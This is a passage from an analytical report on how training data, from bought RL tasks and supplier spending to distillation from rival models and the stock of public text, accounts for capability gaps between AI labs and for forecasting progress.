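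The estimate is too low if the legal tasks also made B's model better at other subjects, because it attributes any general improvement to other causes. B may also have used extra RL compute on law, as a lab that has just bought legal tasks almost certainly would, and in that case the estimate is too high. Comparing leads by subject can help rule out general causes, but it can't separate the effect of the tasks from the effect of the compute used to train on them. The larger problem is that labs don't announce their purchases. An advert for a civil rights attorney shows that somebody wants legal data, but it is only useful here if it names the buyer.

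The best available evidence compares subjects over time, for the field as a whole. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examined four measures of capability: Epoch's own index (the ECI), METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML V2, which asks models to write machine-learning code for unusual problems. The study fitted eight curves to each measure, from a straight line to one that reaches infinity at a finite date. It tested each curve by fitting it to the earlier data and checking how well it predicted the next six months.

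Progress on the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index had clearly sped up since 2023. Two straight lines fitted this progress best, one for reasoning models and one for other models. Reasoning models started with a jump in ability and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. Progress on the WeirdML index did not speed up, and a single straight line fitted it best.

Progress didn't speed up on WeirdML V2, which gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests this is because recent reinforcement learning hasn't focused on that kind of setting. The other measures consist mostly of programming and mathematics, which labs deliberately targeted and where a computer can check the answers. We would expect this pattern if progress came largely from practice on particular tasks.

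It is weak evidence for data by itself, though. Only about a year of WeirdML data predates reasoning models, so a real change in the rate of progress could have gone undetected. During the same few months, labs also began using more RL compute and letting models reason at length before answering, and any of these changes could have contributed. The study also pools all the labs, so it measures the field's progress and not the gap between any two labs.

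Lambert notes that open-weight models trail closed ones by an unusually wide margin on WeirdML and on ARC-AGI 2, a set of abstract puzzles. If the closed labs' lead came mainly from tasks bought for popular subjects, the gap should be smaller on tests like these, which training rarely targets.

A likely explanation is that post-training data can narrow a gap as well as open one. On a popular coding benchmark, a follower can make up for less compute or a weaker base model by buying or building tasks that resemble the test. It can't do this for an unusual test, so the underlying difference shows. Lambert thinks Chinese labs will keep up as long as somebody can build environments that are part of the Intelligence Index or mirror it. If so, data's share of the measured gap on popular benchmarks could be negative, because the follower would have better-matched data while the leader had more of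 everything else. Another possible explanation is that the leader's broader collection of private tasks produces skills that carry over to unusual problems. Lambert's comparison doesn't show which explanation is right.

The leading labs may have a larger advantage in the next subjects. The closed labs are moving into accounting, law and healthcare, where tasks need specialist knowledge and often connections to specialist software, and where data is more private than code. Lambert expects open models to struggle here but warns that there is very little evidence about anyone's ability in these fields. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) also predicts that open models will not keep up in every area. By then, CAISI had reported that the gap was widening (Brand and Lambert, 2026, *Latest open artifacts (#21)*). Its tests covered five domains, and a general cause, such as compute,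 would explain a gap that widens across all five at least as well as data purchases in one subject would.

Training data for science is scarce. *The Jagged AI Frontier* points out that published papers record the end of the scientific process, while failed experiments, measurements and arguments between colleagues rarely reach the web. Synthetic data can't easily make up for this, because checking a claim often takes a real experiment. In mathematics, by contrast, Alibaba used synthetic data to help gather up to a trillion tokens of text for its Qwen2.5-Math models. An AI lab with access to working laboratories would have an advantage that rivals couldn't copy by buying more chips.

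### What labs spend on data

Spending on post-training data is easier to trace than the tasks labs train on. OpenAI and Anthropic have not disclosed their spending, so the best figures come from their suppliers.

Mercor, which hires professionals to write tasks and mark models' work, has the most detailed accounts of any supplier. Its customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026) relays a report by The Information, based on a financial document, that Mercor's revenue was $614 million in the first half of 2026, more than in all of 2025. About 91% of this, or about $560 million, came from companies that make foundation models. In June, Mercor's revenue was running at $2 billion a year.

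Mercor passes about two thirds of its revenue to contractors. For the first half of 2026 that is roughly $410 million, enough for a million hours of work even if everyone earned the $400 hourly rate. Foody (2026) announced in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* that the company raised $750 million in November at a valuation of $20 billion.

Adding Millidge's 2025 figures for Scale AI and Surge AI to Mercor's June rate gives the three suppliers a combined revenue of about $4 billion a year from all customers. This total is rough because it mixes two years and leaves out smaller firms.

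The compute bills are much larger:

| Item | Amount | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Three large data suppliers, revenue from all customers | about $4 billion a year | 2025 and 2026 |
| OpenAI, compute for research and development | about $5 billion | 2024 |
| Anthropic, compute for training | $4.1 billion | 2025 |
| Anthropic, payments for SpaceX's computing capacity | nearly $15 billion a year | three years |

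Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month, according to SpaceX's securities filing, as described in Techopedia's *Anthropic AI's Thirst for Processing is Consuming Nearly All SpaceX's GPU Capacity*. In about six weeks, that adds up to what all of Mercor's AI-lab customers together were paying Mercor in a year, at the June rate. The SpaceX deal is only one of Anthropic's contracts, and *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the company's total compute commitments at roughly $800 billion.

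Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $9.7 billion in 2025, including $4.1 billion on training compute and $2.7 billion on running models for customers. The remaining $2.9 billion is a ceiling on its data purchases, since it also had to cover salaries, offices and everything else. Salaries must have taken a large part of it, so Anthropic probably spent far less on data than on training compute.

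The upper bound for OpenAI is looser. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* reports that OpenAI's audited accounts for 2025 show $34 billion in costs, close to half of it paid to Microsoft. Mercor's 2025 revenue was below $614 million. Even if OpenAI had been Mercor's only customer, its payments to Mercor would have been less than 2% of its costs.

Smaller labs may devote a larger share of their budgets to data. *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (EconoTimes, 2026) relays a Forbes estimate that the six largest Chinese labs spend about $500 million a year with American data-labelling firms, an average of $83 million per lab. The estimate covers more than RL environments. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) reports, from stock-market filings, that two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, spent $141 million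 and $216 million respectively on research compute in twelve-month periods ending in 2025. The years don't match, and neither company is necessarily an average buyer of data, but data could plausibly cost labs of this size at least a third as much as research compute.

### Why a small budget share can go with a large effect

If labs spend a few cents on data for every dollar of compute, it doesn't follow that data explains a few per cent of the capability gap, even under assumptions that make spending as informative as possible.

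Suppose capability depends on compute X and data Y according to

C = a × ln(X) + b × ln(Y)

where a and b measure how much each input matters. A lab that wants the most capability from a fixed budget will divide its money between X and Y in the ratio a to b. If it spends 95% on compute and 5% on data, then a is 19 times b, and a doubling of data is worth only a nineteenth as much as a doubling of compute.

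Suppose the leader has 1.2 times the follower's compute and ten times its data. Weighted by budget share, the 0.26 doublings of compute contribute 0.95 × 0.26 = 0.25, and the 3.32 doublings of data contribute 0.05 × 3.32 = 0.17. Data accounts for 40% of the gap, although it takes up only 5% of the budget. The budget share determines how much each doubling contributes, but the gap also depends on how many doublings separate the two labs, and labs may differ far more in data than in compute.

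The assumption that labs can buy as much data as they want may also be false. In May 2025 Redwood Research thought that a shortage of useful environments was limiting how far labs could scale up reinforcement learning, though it expected supply to catch up fairly soon. During such a shortage, a lab has money and chips but not enough tasks to use them on, so one more good task is worth more than its price. Low spending on data during a shortage may only reflect limited supply.

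Payments to suppliers leave out much of the cost of data, including the salaries of a lab's own engineers who build environments and the compute used when models write tasks. Denain and Wu estimate that only about 10% of OpenAI's $5 billion of research compute in 2024 went to the final training runs of released models. The other $4.5 billion paid for experiments, unreleased models and generating synthetic data, among other things. If a tenth of that $4.5 billion went to generating data, it would amount to $450 million.

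Prices also differ between buyers. According to Lambert, a few American labs pay huge sums for new environments and datasets, and fast followers, often in China, buy them later at a steep discount. A follower's $83 million might therefore buy as many tasks as a leader got for several times that amount. The discounted tasks could even suit the follower better, because the leader's model can't learn from a task it always solves, but a weaker model that solves it a quarter of the time still can.

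Resale should also shorten any lead that comes from bought data. Mercor plans to open an Asian office next year to win customers that include Chinese model developers, according to The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*. Brendan Foody, Mercor's chief executive, writes that developers of open models are already adopting what the company built for the frontier labs. But some buyers reportedly pay for exclusive rights, and tasks that a lab builds for itself never reach the market.

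An interruption in supply could give a cleaner measurement than totals. Meta suspended its work with Mercor after a security breach in the spring of 2026 and had not resumed it by July. If Meta's models had then become worse only in the subjects Mercor covered, that would be some evidence of the data's value. But Meta had invested in Scale AI a year earlier and could have turned to it instead, so even a clear result would only show the value of one supplier over another.

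### Retraining without the data

An ablation can measure the effect of post-training data without guesses about purchases. The experimenter post-trains two copies of the same pretrained model, one on the full set of tasks and the other with one batch of tasks removed. Both runs must use the same method and the same number of attempts, with other tasks replacing the removed ones. Otherwise the second model also gets less practice, and the result mixes the effects of compute and data. The experimenter then tests both models in the subject of the removed tasks and in unrelated subjects.

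硅星人 reports that Chinese model developers have begun to calculate the return on each data purchase, run ablations on the data and blacklist suppliers whose material turns out to be messy. The developers have little reason to publish their results, because rivals could learn from them which data is worth buying.

Leaving out one batch at a time can understate the data's contribution when batches overlap. Suppose a lab buys similar accounting tasks from two suppliers. Removing either set barely lowers the model's score, because the other covers the same skills, but removing both might lower it by 10 points. Adding up the two single ablations would wrongly suggest that accounting data contributes almost nothing. To measure how much of a gap between two labs comes from data, the experimenter has to remove all the data that the other lab lacks in a single ablation.

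Developers of fully open models can run such experiments in public. Ai2, for example, releases the data for each training stage of its OLMo models. However, scores published after each stage do not isolate the effect of the data. If a mathematics score rises by 10 points after reinforcement learning, the rise is the combined effect of the method, the compute and the problems. Separating these effects requires a crossed design, like the one for pretraining corpora, that pairs old and new problems with old and new training methods.

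Existing statistics on open-weight models don't isolate the contribution of post-training data. In Ivanov's central estimate, about half of these models' progress comes from improvements that don't show up in pretraining loss. That half also includes better training methods and more RL compute, so the share due to expert examples and RL tasks is probably a good deal smaller.

With a smaller version of the experiment, a lab could at least rank two suppliers' tasks by briefly training a small model on each set and comparing the scores, much as UltraFineWeb's developers did with candidate text. The ranking might change in a larger model, especially for RL tasks, because a small model learns nothing from problems it can never solve. The experiment would therefore favour easy tasks over the hard ones that a frontier model needs.

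### Higher scores and real ability

All of these estimates rely on test scores, which post-training data can easily raise without improving much else. Developers use benchmarks to find a model's weaknesses and then generate data to fix them, so the model can become used to the type and format of a benchmark's questions even if it hasn't memorised the answers. *The Jagged AI Frontier* gives this as the reason some models do very well on benchmarks but disappoint users.

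Labs have commercial reasons to target benchmarks deliberately. Lambert presumes that leading Chinese developers focus on benchmarks slightly more than the closed American labs do, because they want to be seen as close behind the best models. 硅星人 relays reports of data buyers purchasing questions to climb the rankings. American labs have similar problems. Lambert describes Google's Gemini 3 as having incredible benchmark scores but being remarkably irrelevant to the AI agents people use.

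Benchmarks can also reward the wrong thing because their scorers are faulty. OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, which relies on hidden tests like those in the leap-day example. An audit of 138 of its tasks found substantial flaws in 82 (59.4%), so at least 16% of the benchmark's 500 tasks are flawed. If two models are a few points apart, the difference could come from which faulty tests each happens to pass, and a lab whose training tasks share the same quirks would have an advantage that doesn't help people who use its models.

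Lambert raises most of these worries, but he also argues that it would be naive to think Chinese labs keep up only by overfitting. He says their models are strong and do unexpectedly well on many obscure benchmarks that nobody would bother to train for. When people use the models, they find specific weaknesses. The models handle very long inputs less well, and users have to restart agent sessions more often than with Claude or OpenAI's Codex.

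Targeting a test can also teach the skill it measures. A model that has learned to repair thousands of real repositories is useful to anyone with a similar repository, and according to *The Jagged AI Frontier*, the same steady collection of better data made coding models useful to many developers. Leading labs probably also have internal benchmarks based on what their users ask for, so some of their targeting is aimed at real work. It is less clear how far such training carries over to other work, since progress on WeirdML, another coding benchmark, didn't speed up.

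The choice of test therefore matters more for estimating how much post-training data contributes to the gap between labs than for estimating the contribution of compute. In the earlier comparison, open models lagged about four months further behind on private benchmarks than on public ones. If targeting explained the whole difference, public tests would understate the gap by four months. But the two sets of benchmarks also cover different skills, so four months is closer to an upper limit. An analyst who wants to measure the real ability gained from data needs tests whose questions neither lab has seen, in formats neither has practised. Such tests are harder to build and quickly go out of date.

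## Allowing for data taken from a competitor's model

The estimates so far assume that a lab collected, bought or made its own training data. A lab can also train on text written by a rival's model, which is a form of distillation. When a follower does this with a leader's model, its scores partly reflect the chips, research and expert examples that the leader paid for. The leader's compute and data may therefore explain much of why the gap between the two labs is small, and an analyst who credits the small gap entirely to the follower's data will misjudge both labs.

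### What a student model learns from a teacher

In the original technique, a "student" model learns to match the probabilities that a "teacher" model assigns to every possible next token. After "she poured the tea into a", the teacher might give 60% to "cup", 25% to "mug" and 5% to "flask". Ordinary pretraining text would show the student only the word that came next.

Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* points out that companies selling access to closed models don't expose this information. A rival has only the finished text to work with, so it writes prompts, collects the teacher's answers, filters out the bad ones and fine-tunes its own model to predict the rest. This is training on synthetic data, though most people now call it distillation too.

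The compute used to train a student model is a small fraction of the total needed to produce it. *Apertus LLM Family Expansion via Distillation and Quantization* (2026) gives figures for a project that used its own 8-billion-parameter model as the teacher and had full access to its probabilities. Training a 1.5-billion-parameter student took 0.8 × 10²² FLOP, a seventh of what SmolLM2, a model of similar size, needed. Including the compute that the teacher used to produce its probabilities reduces the saving to a factor of 2.5. The teacher's pretraining took 3.7 × 10²³ FLOP, about 46 times as much as the student's training, and a lab that uses a competitor's model as the teacher doesn't have to supply that compute.

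Much of the value of a competitor's outputs lies in the reasoning they contain. *The Distillation Game* (2026) fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on mathematics problems. With only questions and final answers, the model scored 3% on GSM8K, a set of school word problems. With reasoning written by commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, it scored 52% to 55%. On the harder MATH benchmark, adding the reasoning raised the score from 11% to between 12% and 16%, so reasoning seems to help much less when the problems are too hard for the student model.

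Closed labs now tend to hide or summarise their models' reasoning. Lambert thinks Google probably stopped showing Gemini's reasoning for fear of distillation. *The Distillation Game* found that training on summaries still helps a student model, but less than training on full reasoning.

Distillation can't directly advance the frontier, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, but Lambert gives a partial exception. Anthropic's mid-sized Claude Sonnet was for a time better than the larger Claude Opus, largely because Anthropic had distilled it well from versions of Opus. A distilled model can surpass the model it learned from, but the lab that owns the original is usually already training its successor.

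### Gains measured in public models

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) collects the public evidence on how much compute distillation saves. In the most detailed case, DeepSeek fine-tuned several of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models on outputs from its own reasoning model, R1. The benchmarks are AIME and MATH, both competition mathematics, and GPQA, which has graduate-level multiple-choice science questions.

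| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen2.5 student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen2.5 student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen2.5 student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen2.5 student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The largest student scores nearly as high as R1 on MATH but 9 points lower on GPQA. The smallest scores 13 points lower than R1 on MATH and 38 points lower on GPQA, where random guessing among four options would score 25%. A small model can apparently learn a teacher's method much more easily than it can store the teacher's knowledge.

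Epoch AI estimates that matching the students' GPQA scores without distillation would have taken several times as much pretraining compute, and matching their MATH scores would have taken several orders of magnitude more. A multiplier that varies so much between two tests can't be applied to general ability, so Epoch AI looked for cases where a model performed well across many benchmarks.

Ai2's Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on a sixth as many tokens, which by the rule of thumb takes a sixth of the compute. Ai2's recipe included other improvements, so distillation contributed at most a 6-fold saving. That figure also leaves out the compute used to produce the synthetic text, which Lambert, who worked on Olmo 3, says took millions of GPU-hours.

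The other case is OpenAI's "mini" models, distilled from its larger ones. Epoch AI thinks, based on their speed, that they plausibly have several times fewer parameters, yet human voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini only about 56% of the time. The mini models do worse on tests that need a lot of factual recall. Neither case measures compute directly, and Epoch AI draws only the weak conclusion that distillation can make a lab's compute several times more effective.

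Training on another model's output also doesn't take much text. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples from R1 of around 5,000 tokens each, or about 4 billion tokens in all. Alibaba had already pretrained the Qwen models on trillions of tokens, so the R1 text probably did more to improve how they used what they had already learned than to add new knowledge.

### The accusations of 2026

On 23 February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese labs of running large campaigns to train on Claude's outputs, against its terms of service. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives these figures:

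| Lab | Exchanges with Claude | What the lab sought |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers for reinforcement learning, rewriting politically sensitive replies |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | Agentic reasoning, coding, data analysis, computer use, vision |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | Agentic coding and tool use |

When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours, so it evidently saw value in distilling from the newest model.

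Anthropic also claims that these labs' fast progress depends "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models. Counts of exchanges can't establish that, and Anthropic published no estimate of how much any rival's model improved. Anthropic competes with all three labs and uses the claim to defend American export controls on chips. None of the three had responded when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* appeared.

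In June, Anthropic told US senators that Alibaba's Qwen lab had run nearly 29 million exchanges with Claude between April and June (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*). That is more than the February total for all three labs. In July, the White House official Michael Kratsios alleged that Moonshot had distilled Claude Fable 5 on a large scale for its Kimi K3 model (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*).

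Huang Zhenxin, who runs Moonshot's enterprise business, denied the accusation that K3 was a distilled model and credited original changes to its architecture (李, 2026, *Kimi K3火了，月之暗面回应争议*). Another employee, Randy Xia, joked that Moonshot deserved a world record, since by Xia's dates Fable came out only 15 days before K3 (华尔街见闻, *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼*). The interval was probably longer, because Artificial Analysis had tested Fable 5 in June, but a few weeks is still very short for training a frontier model. Outside researchers interviewed by Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, saw no evidence for the accusation. The timing is evidence only against K3 having learned much from Fable, since Moonshot could have used text from older Claude models.

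In September the NSA, the FBI and CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, made the broadest claim. They named six Chinese labs and called distillation "the core — not merely a supplement" of the labs' strategy, according to Caixin Global's *AI Distillation in China Leaves US Tech Giants at Odds* (2026). *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), in the state-run *Global Times*, reported that China's Ministry of Commerce called the allegations groundless and said developers everywhere, including American ones, use the technique. At the end of the month OpenAI accused Moonshot of distilling models, according to Ruberry's *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (2026).

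### How much the text could have helped

Lambert assumes 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, which gives Moonshot and MiniMax a combined 150 to 400 billion tokens. Epoch AI's lower figure for MiniMax alone is 100 billion, or 25 times what DeepSeek used to distil R1. Lambert thinks this much text could meaningfully improve a model's post-training. Olmo 3's fine-tuning set had 20 billion tokens, and a set ten times larger would have been reasonable.

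Lambert considers DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges negligible. They number less than a fifth of the examples in the R1 experiment. At 10,000 to 25,000 tokens each, though, they would hold 1.5 to 3.8 billion tokens, not far short of the 4 billion that the R1 students learned from. Their purpose is more likely why they are unimportant, since part of the traffic was for grading answers and for politically sensitive replies.

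More text from a better teacher doesn't reliably make a better student. Researchers have often found that a given teacher's outputs make the student worse, and Lambert's later post *How distillation is used today* adds that the best teacher is often a smaller and unexpected model. Distillation helps most when a lab starts almost from scratch in a field. Lambert's example is CritPt, a physics benchmark on which American labs are far ahead. A follower could collect a first set of worked solutions from a frontier model, but would still have a great deal of work left.

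Most of that work is reinforcement learning. A rival's outputs can't replace the model's own attempts, and generating those attempts takes most of the compute. Lambert therefore thinks distillation is losing importance as labs devote more of their training to reinforcement learning.

In *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, Beren Millidge (2026) argues that training on text from a stronger model mainly gives reinforcement learning a starting point. Even this starting point is optional, because DeepSeek's R1 paper also described a model that learned to reason by reinforcement learning alone, though less efficiently. Millidge compares distillation to American labs paying experts to write out solutions. Chinese labs could hire their own experts, but they copy from models because it is far cheaper. Millidge's lab, Zyphra, also distils from other models, which gives Millidge both direct experience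 of the technique and a reason to defend it.

ByteDance may offer a rough comparison. *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful* (Stan, 2026) reports that the company's founder, Zhang Yiming, barred its researchers from distilling rival models that year and accepted slower progress as a result. Epoch AI guesses that ByteDance's Doubao Pro model is inefficient for its size, as we would expect if the ban hurt its models. But xAI's Grok models look inefficient too, and a guess about one model can't separate the effect of the ban from the effects of everything else ByteDance does differently.

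### Working through a tenfold compute gap

Epoch AI asks whether a lab with a tenth of the leader's compute can keep up. The ratio is realistic, since Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.ai) combined.

If distillation makes the follower's compute go g times further, the remaining gap is 10/g. Tenfold compute is worth about 9.2 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index by the conversion used earlier, so each value of g also leaves a gap in points:

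| Gain from distillation (g) | Compute gap that remains | Share of the gap closed, in doublings | Points remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (none) | 10 | 0% | 9.2 |
| 3 | 3.3 | 48% | 4.8 |
| 5 | 2 | 70% | 2.8 |
| 6 (Olmo 3's upper limit) | 1.7 | 78% | 2.0 |

A several-fold gain therefore closes between half and four fifths of the gap. Epoch AI concludes that labs with a tenth of the compute probably can't make up the whole difference, although it calls its evidence limited and doesn't rule out that they could. Two other routes help even less. Followers can invent better methods, but leaders have more compute for experiments and can pay researchers more. Followers can also copy published or leaked ideas, but leaders can do the same, especially when followers release their models openly.

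Two models in Epoch AI's dataset allow a rough check. Epoch lists 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP for Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, from January 2026, and a speculative 6.6 × 10²⁵ for OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025. With eleven times the compute, GPT-5 should have been about 9.7 points ahead, but it scored 150.0 to K2.5's 148.2. K2.5 made up the difference through other advantages equivalent to about 7 times the compute. General progress over those five and a half months would account for a factor of 1.7 if software improves threefold a year, or 3 if it improves tenfold. That leaves a factor of roughly 2.5 to 4.5 for Moonshot's own engineering and anything it took from rivals. This fits a several-fold gain but doesn't show how much of it came from distillation.

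The case against Epoch AI's conclusion is that open-weight models stay only months behind, about three by Raschka's count, even though most come from labs with far less compute. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) finds that the lag is also shrinking. It divides the history of language models into three eras and measures how long open models took to match the first leading closed model of each. DeepSeek took 8.5 months to match OpenAI's o1-preview, which opened the reasoning era. In the current era of AI agents, Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 in 4.8 months and GLM-5.2 passed GPT-5.2 in 6 months. The paper concludes that the time halves with each era, and names distillation as one reason why no lab's advance stays secret.

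The trend covers only three eras, and the fall from 8.5 months to 6 is less than a halving. By the time a competitor matches the first model of an era, the lab that made it has usually released something better, so the competitor is still behind. Cloutier and colleagues found that Kimi K3 scored higher than Claude Fable 5 on their own set of benchmarks, but they still prefer Fable for daily work.

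A lag of a few months can also reflect a large disadvantage, because the frontier moves fast. Since January 2026, a four-month lag has corresponded to 8 points, or 2 points a month. At that pace, a lab with a tenth of the compute and nothing to offset the gap would be only about 4.6 months behind.

### Which part to call the follower's data

The measured gap of 8 points is equivalent to about 7.4 times the effective compute. If the leaders have 10 times the compute, the followers make up a net factor of only 1.35 through everything else. Suppose distillation is worth a factor of 4 to them. Then the leaders' own data and algorithms must be about 3 times better, cancelling most of the gain:

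| Source of the gap | Multiplier in the leader's favour | Doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | 10 | 3.32 |
| Leader's own data and algorithms | 3 | 1.58 |
| Text taken from the leader's model | 1/4 | −2.00 |
| Measured gap | 7.5 | 2.91 |

An analyst who didn't know about the copying would see a 7.5-fold gap and a 10-fold difference in compute, and would naturally infer that the follower's own data and algorithms are a third better than the leader's, when in this example they are three times worse. Compute would seem to explain 114% of the gap and data and algorithms minus 14%. Without the copying, the gap would be 30-fold, with 68% of it from compute and 32% from the leader's data and algorithms.

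The factor of 4 is a gain from data, since it reached the follower as training text, but it doesn't show that the follower is good at producing data, so it belongs on a separate line, as in the table. The follower's own data is the rest of its training data, including its web corpus, the worked solutions it paid for and the RL tasks it built. A regression across labs can't separate the gain from a rival's text from the gain from the follower's own data, and neither can a comparison of spending, because access to a rival's model costs so little compared with training one.

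The separate line would still include some of the follower's own work. Lambert says that finding good prompts is now often the hardest part of collecting such text, and the follower also has to filter the answers. Millidge says that Chinese labs also distil from each other, so not all of the text comes from the leader. A lab could measure the effect of the leader's text by training a second model with that text replaced by the same amount from its own model or an open one.

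### If leaders withheld their models

Epoch AI notes that frontier labs could keep their strongest models to themselves or sell them only to selected customers. If followers then lost a threefold to sixfold gain and could not replace it, they would fall 4.4 to 7.2 points further behind. At 2 points a month, their four-month lag would grow to between six and eight months.

The real increase would probably be smaller and slower, because followers would keep the text they have already collected, could pay experts for more, and could learn from strong open-weight models. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts a temporary setback for the labs that rely on distillation. Independent labs would suffer most, while large technology companies such as Xiaomi and ByteDance have valuable data of their own. The lag could grow more in new subjects like research physics, where followers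 have few other sources.

Release delays already make the public lag shorter than the real one, and withholding would increase the difference. Cloutier and colleagues put the delay at 218 days for GPT-4, and at 114 days for Claude Fable 5 if the underlying Mythos model finished training in mid-February. If the leader took 114 days to release its model, a follower that released its own immediately and seemed four months behind would really be almost eight months behind.

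## Forecasting progress with training data as an input

If the frontier labs stopped selling their best models, followers would lose a source of training text and probably fall further behind. Anyone who saw that coming, and knew what the text was worth, could predict the followers' next models better than by counting chips alone. To be useful in this way, an input to training has to meet three conditions:

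1. Forecasters can measure how much of it a lab will have before the lab trains its next model.
2. They know roughly how much capability a given increase adds.
3. Rivals can't quickly get the same thing.

Whether labs can copy an input matters only for predicting the gaps between them. An input that every lab obtains within months can still help predict the progress of the whole field, but not which lab will lead.

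### Compute and four kinds of data

Compute comes closest to meeting all three. In an article with writers from Google DeepMind, Epoch AI argues that labs decide roughly how much compute a model will use before training it, that auditors can check the figure afterwards, and that it is comparable across organisations. Rivals also need time to match a large amount of compute, since a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026).

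It has become harder to say how much capability a given amount of compute adds. When EU officials drafted the AI Act, pretraining took 90% to 99% of training compute, and more pretraining compute reliably made a stronger model. OpenAI then made o1 by giving a model, probably GPT-4o, some reasoning training and letting it think for longer. Scores rose from 48% to 77% on GPQA Diamond, a hard subset of the GPQA science questions, and from 50% to 95% on MATH Level 5. Epoch AI guesses that the reasoning training took less than a tenth of GPT-4o's pretraining compute, and that using the same compute for more pretraining would have barely changed the scores.

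Compute figures also leave out some of the work that goes into data. Microsoft used GPT-4o to write training text for phi-4, and generating synthetic text took about a quarter of phi-4's pretraining compute budget. Epoch AI's estimates of training compute exclude synthetic data generation.

The total amount of public text is easy to count, and the corpus swaps give a rough idea of its effect in small models. But any lab can download it, and labs don't disclose how much they each use. Licensed text can be exclusive, which keeps it from rivals until the contract ends. Outsiders usually learn of such a deal only if one of the parties announces it, and even then they don't know how much the text improved a model.

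Usage data records what people ask a model to do and how they react to its answers, so a lab needs its own users to collect it. The number of users is a crude measure of how useful the data is, because requests for birthday messages won't teach a model much about chip design. For RL environments, suppliers' revenue is only a rough measure of quantity, because suppliers sell many tasks more than once. How useful a task is also depends on the model that trains on it.

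| Input | Can outsiders measure it in advance? | Do they know its effect? | Is it slow to copy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | Mostly, from chips and power | Roughly, but less well since reasoning training | Yes |
| Public text | The total, but not each lab's use | Roughly, from small models | No |
| Licensed or exclusive text | Only if somebody announces the deal | No | Yes, until the contract ends |
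| Usage data | Poorly, from numbers of users | No | Yes, for labs with few users |
| RL environments | Poorly, from suppliers' revenue | No | Partly |

None of the four kinds of data meets all three conditions for an outsider. A lab is in a better position because it knows what data it has bought and can run ablations. It can also use medium-sized training runs to estimate how much a new corpus would help before committing to a large run.

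### When public text runs out

Forecasters have focused most on the total stock of public text. In *Will we run out of ML data?*, Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues (2022) projected that AI developers would exhaust high-quality language data before 2026 and low-quality language data between 2030 and 2050. They took high-quality text to be a roughly even mix of scraped web pages and curated collections such as books and scientific papers, about 10 trillion tokens in total.

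Two later findings showed that estimate to be far too low. Carefully filtered web text trained models better than curated collections did, which raised the estimate fivefold. Models could also train on the same text several times without much degradation, which raised it by another factor of two to five. Together these corrections raise the estimate from 10 trillion tokens to between 100 and 250 trillion. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024) estimates the effective stock at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% confidence interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion, and gives an 80% chance that language models will fully use it between 2026 and 2032.

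The date the data stock would run out depends heavily on how many tokens a lab uses per parameter. At the Chinchilla ratio of about 20, the 2024 paper estimated that the stock would be enough for a run of 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, which it expected in 2028. Labs often far exceed that ratio. At 5 times the ratio, the stock would last until 2027, and at 100 times, only until 2025. Meta's Llama 3 70B was at about 10 times.

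The rule of thumb for training compute shows why the ratio matters so much. If a lab trains on D tokens at R tokens per parameter, the run takes

F = 6 × (D/R) × D = 6D²/R

With D at 300 trillion, a ratio of 20 gives about 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP, close to the published figure. DeepSeek V4's ratio of 600 gives 9 × 10²⁶. That is less than twice what Epoch AI estimates for the largest training run it lists, xAI's Grok 4 from July 2025, at 5 × 10²⁶. Frontier training compute grows about fivefold a year, so runs would have passed 9 × 10²⁶ around the end of 2025. If the stock estimate is right, a lab that trained at DeepSeek's ratio on the frontier's compute would already have used all the public text worth using. The text would probably run out somewhat later than this suggests, because Epoch AI's compute figures include post-training as well as pretraining, and reinforcement learning doesn't use up web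 text.

So far pretraining hasn't stalled. Cotra and Denain estimate that OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen about seven times faster since February 2026 than before. If public text is running short, OpenAI has found ways around the shortage.

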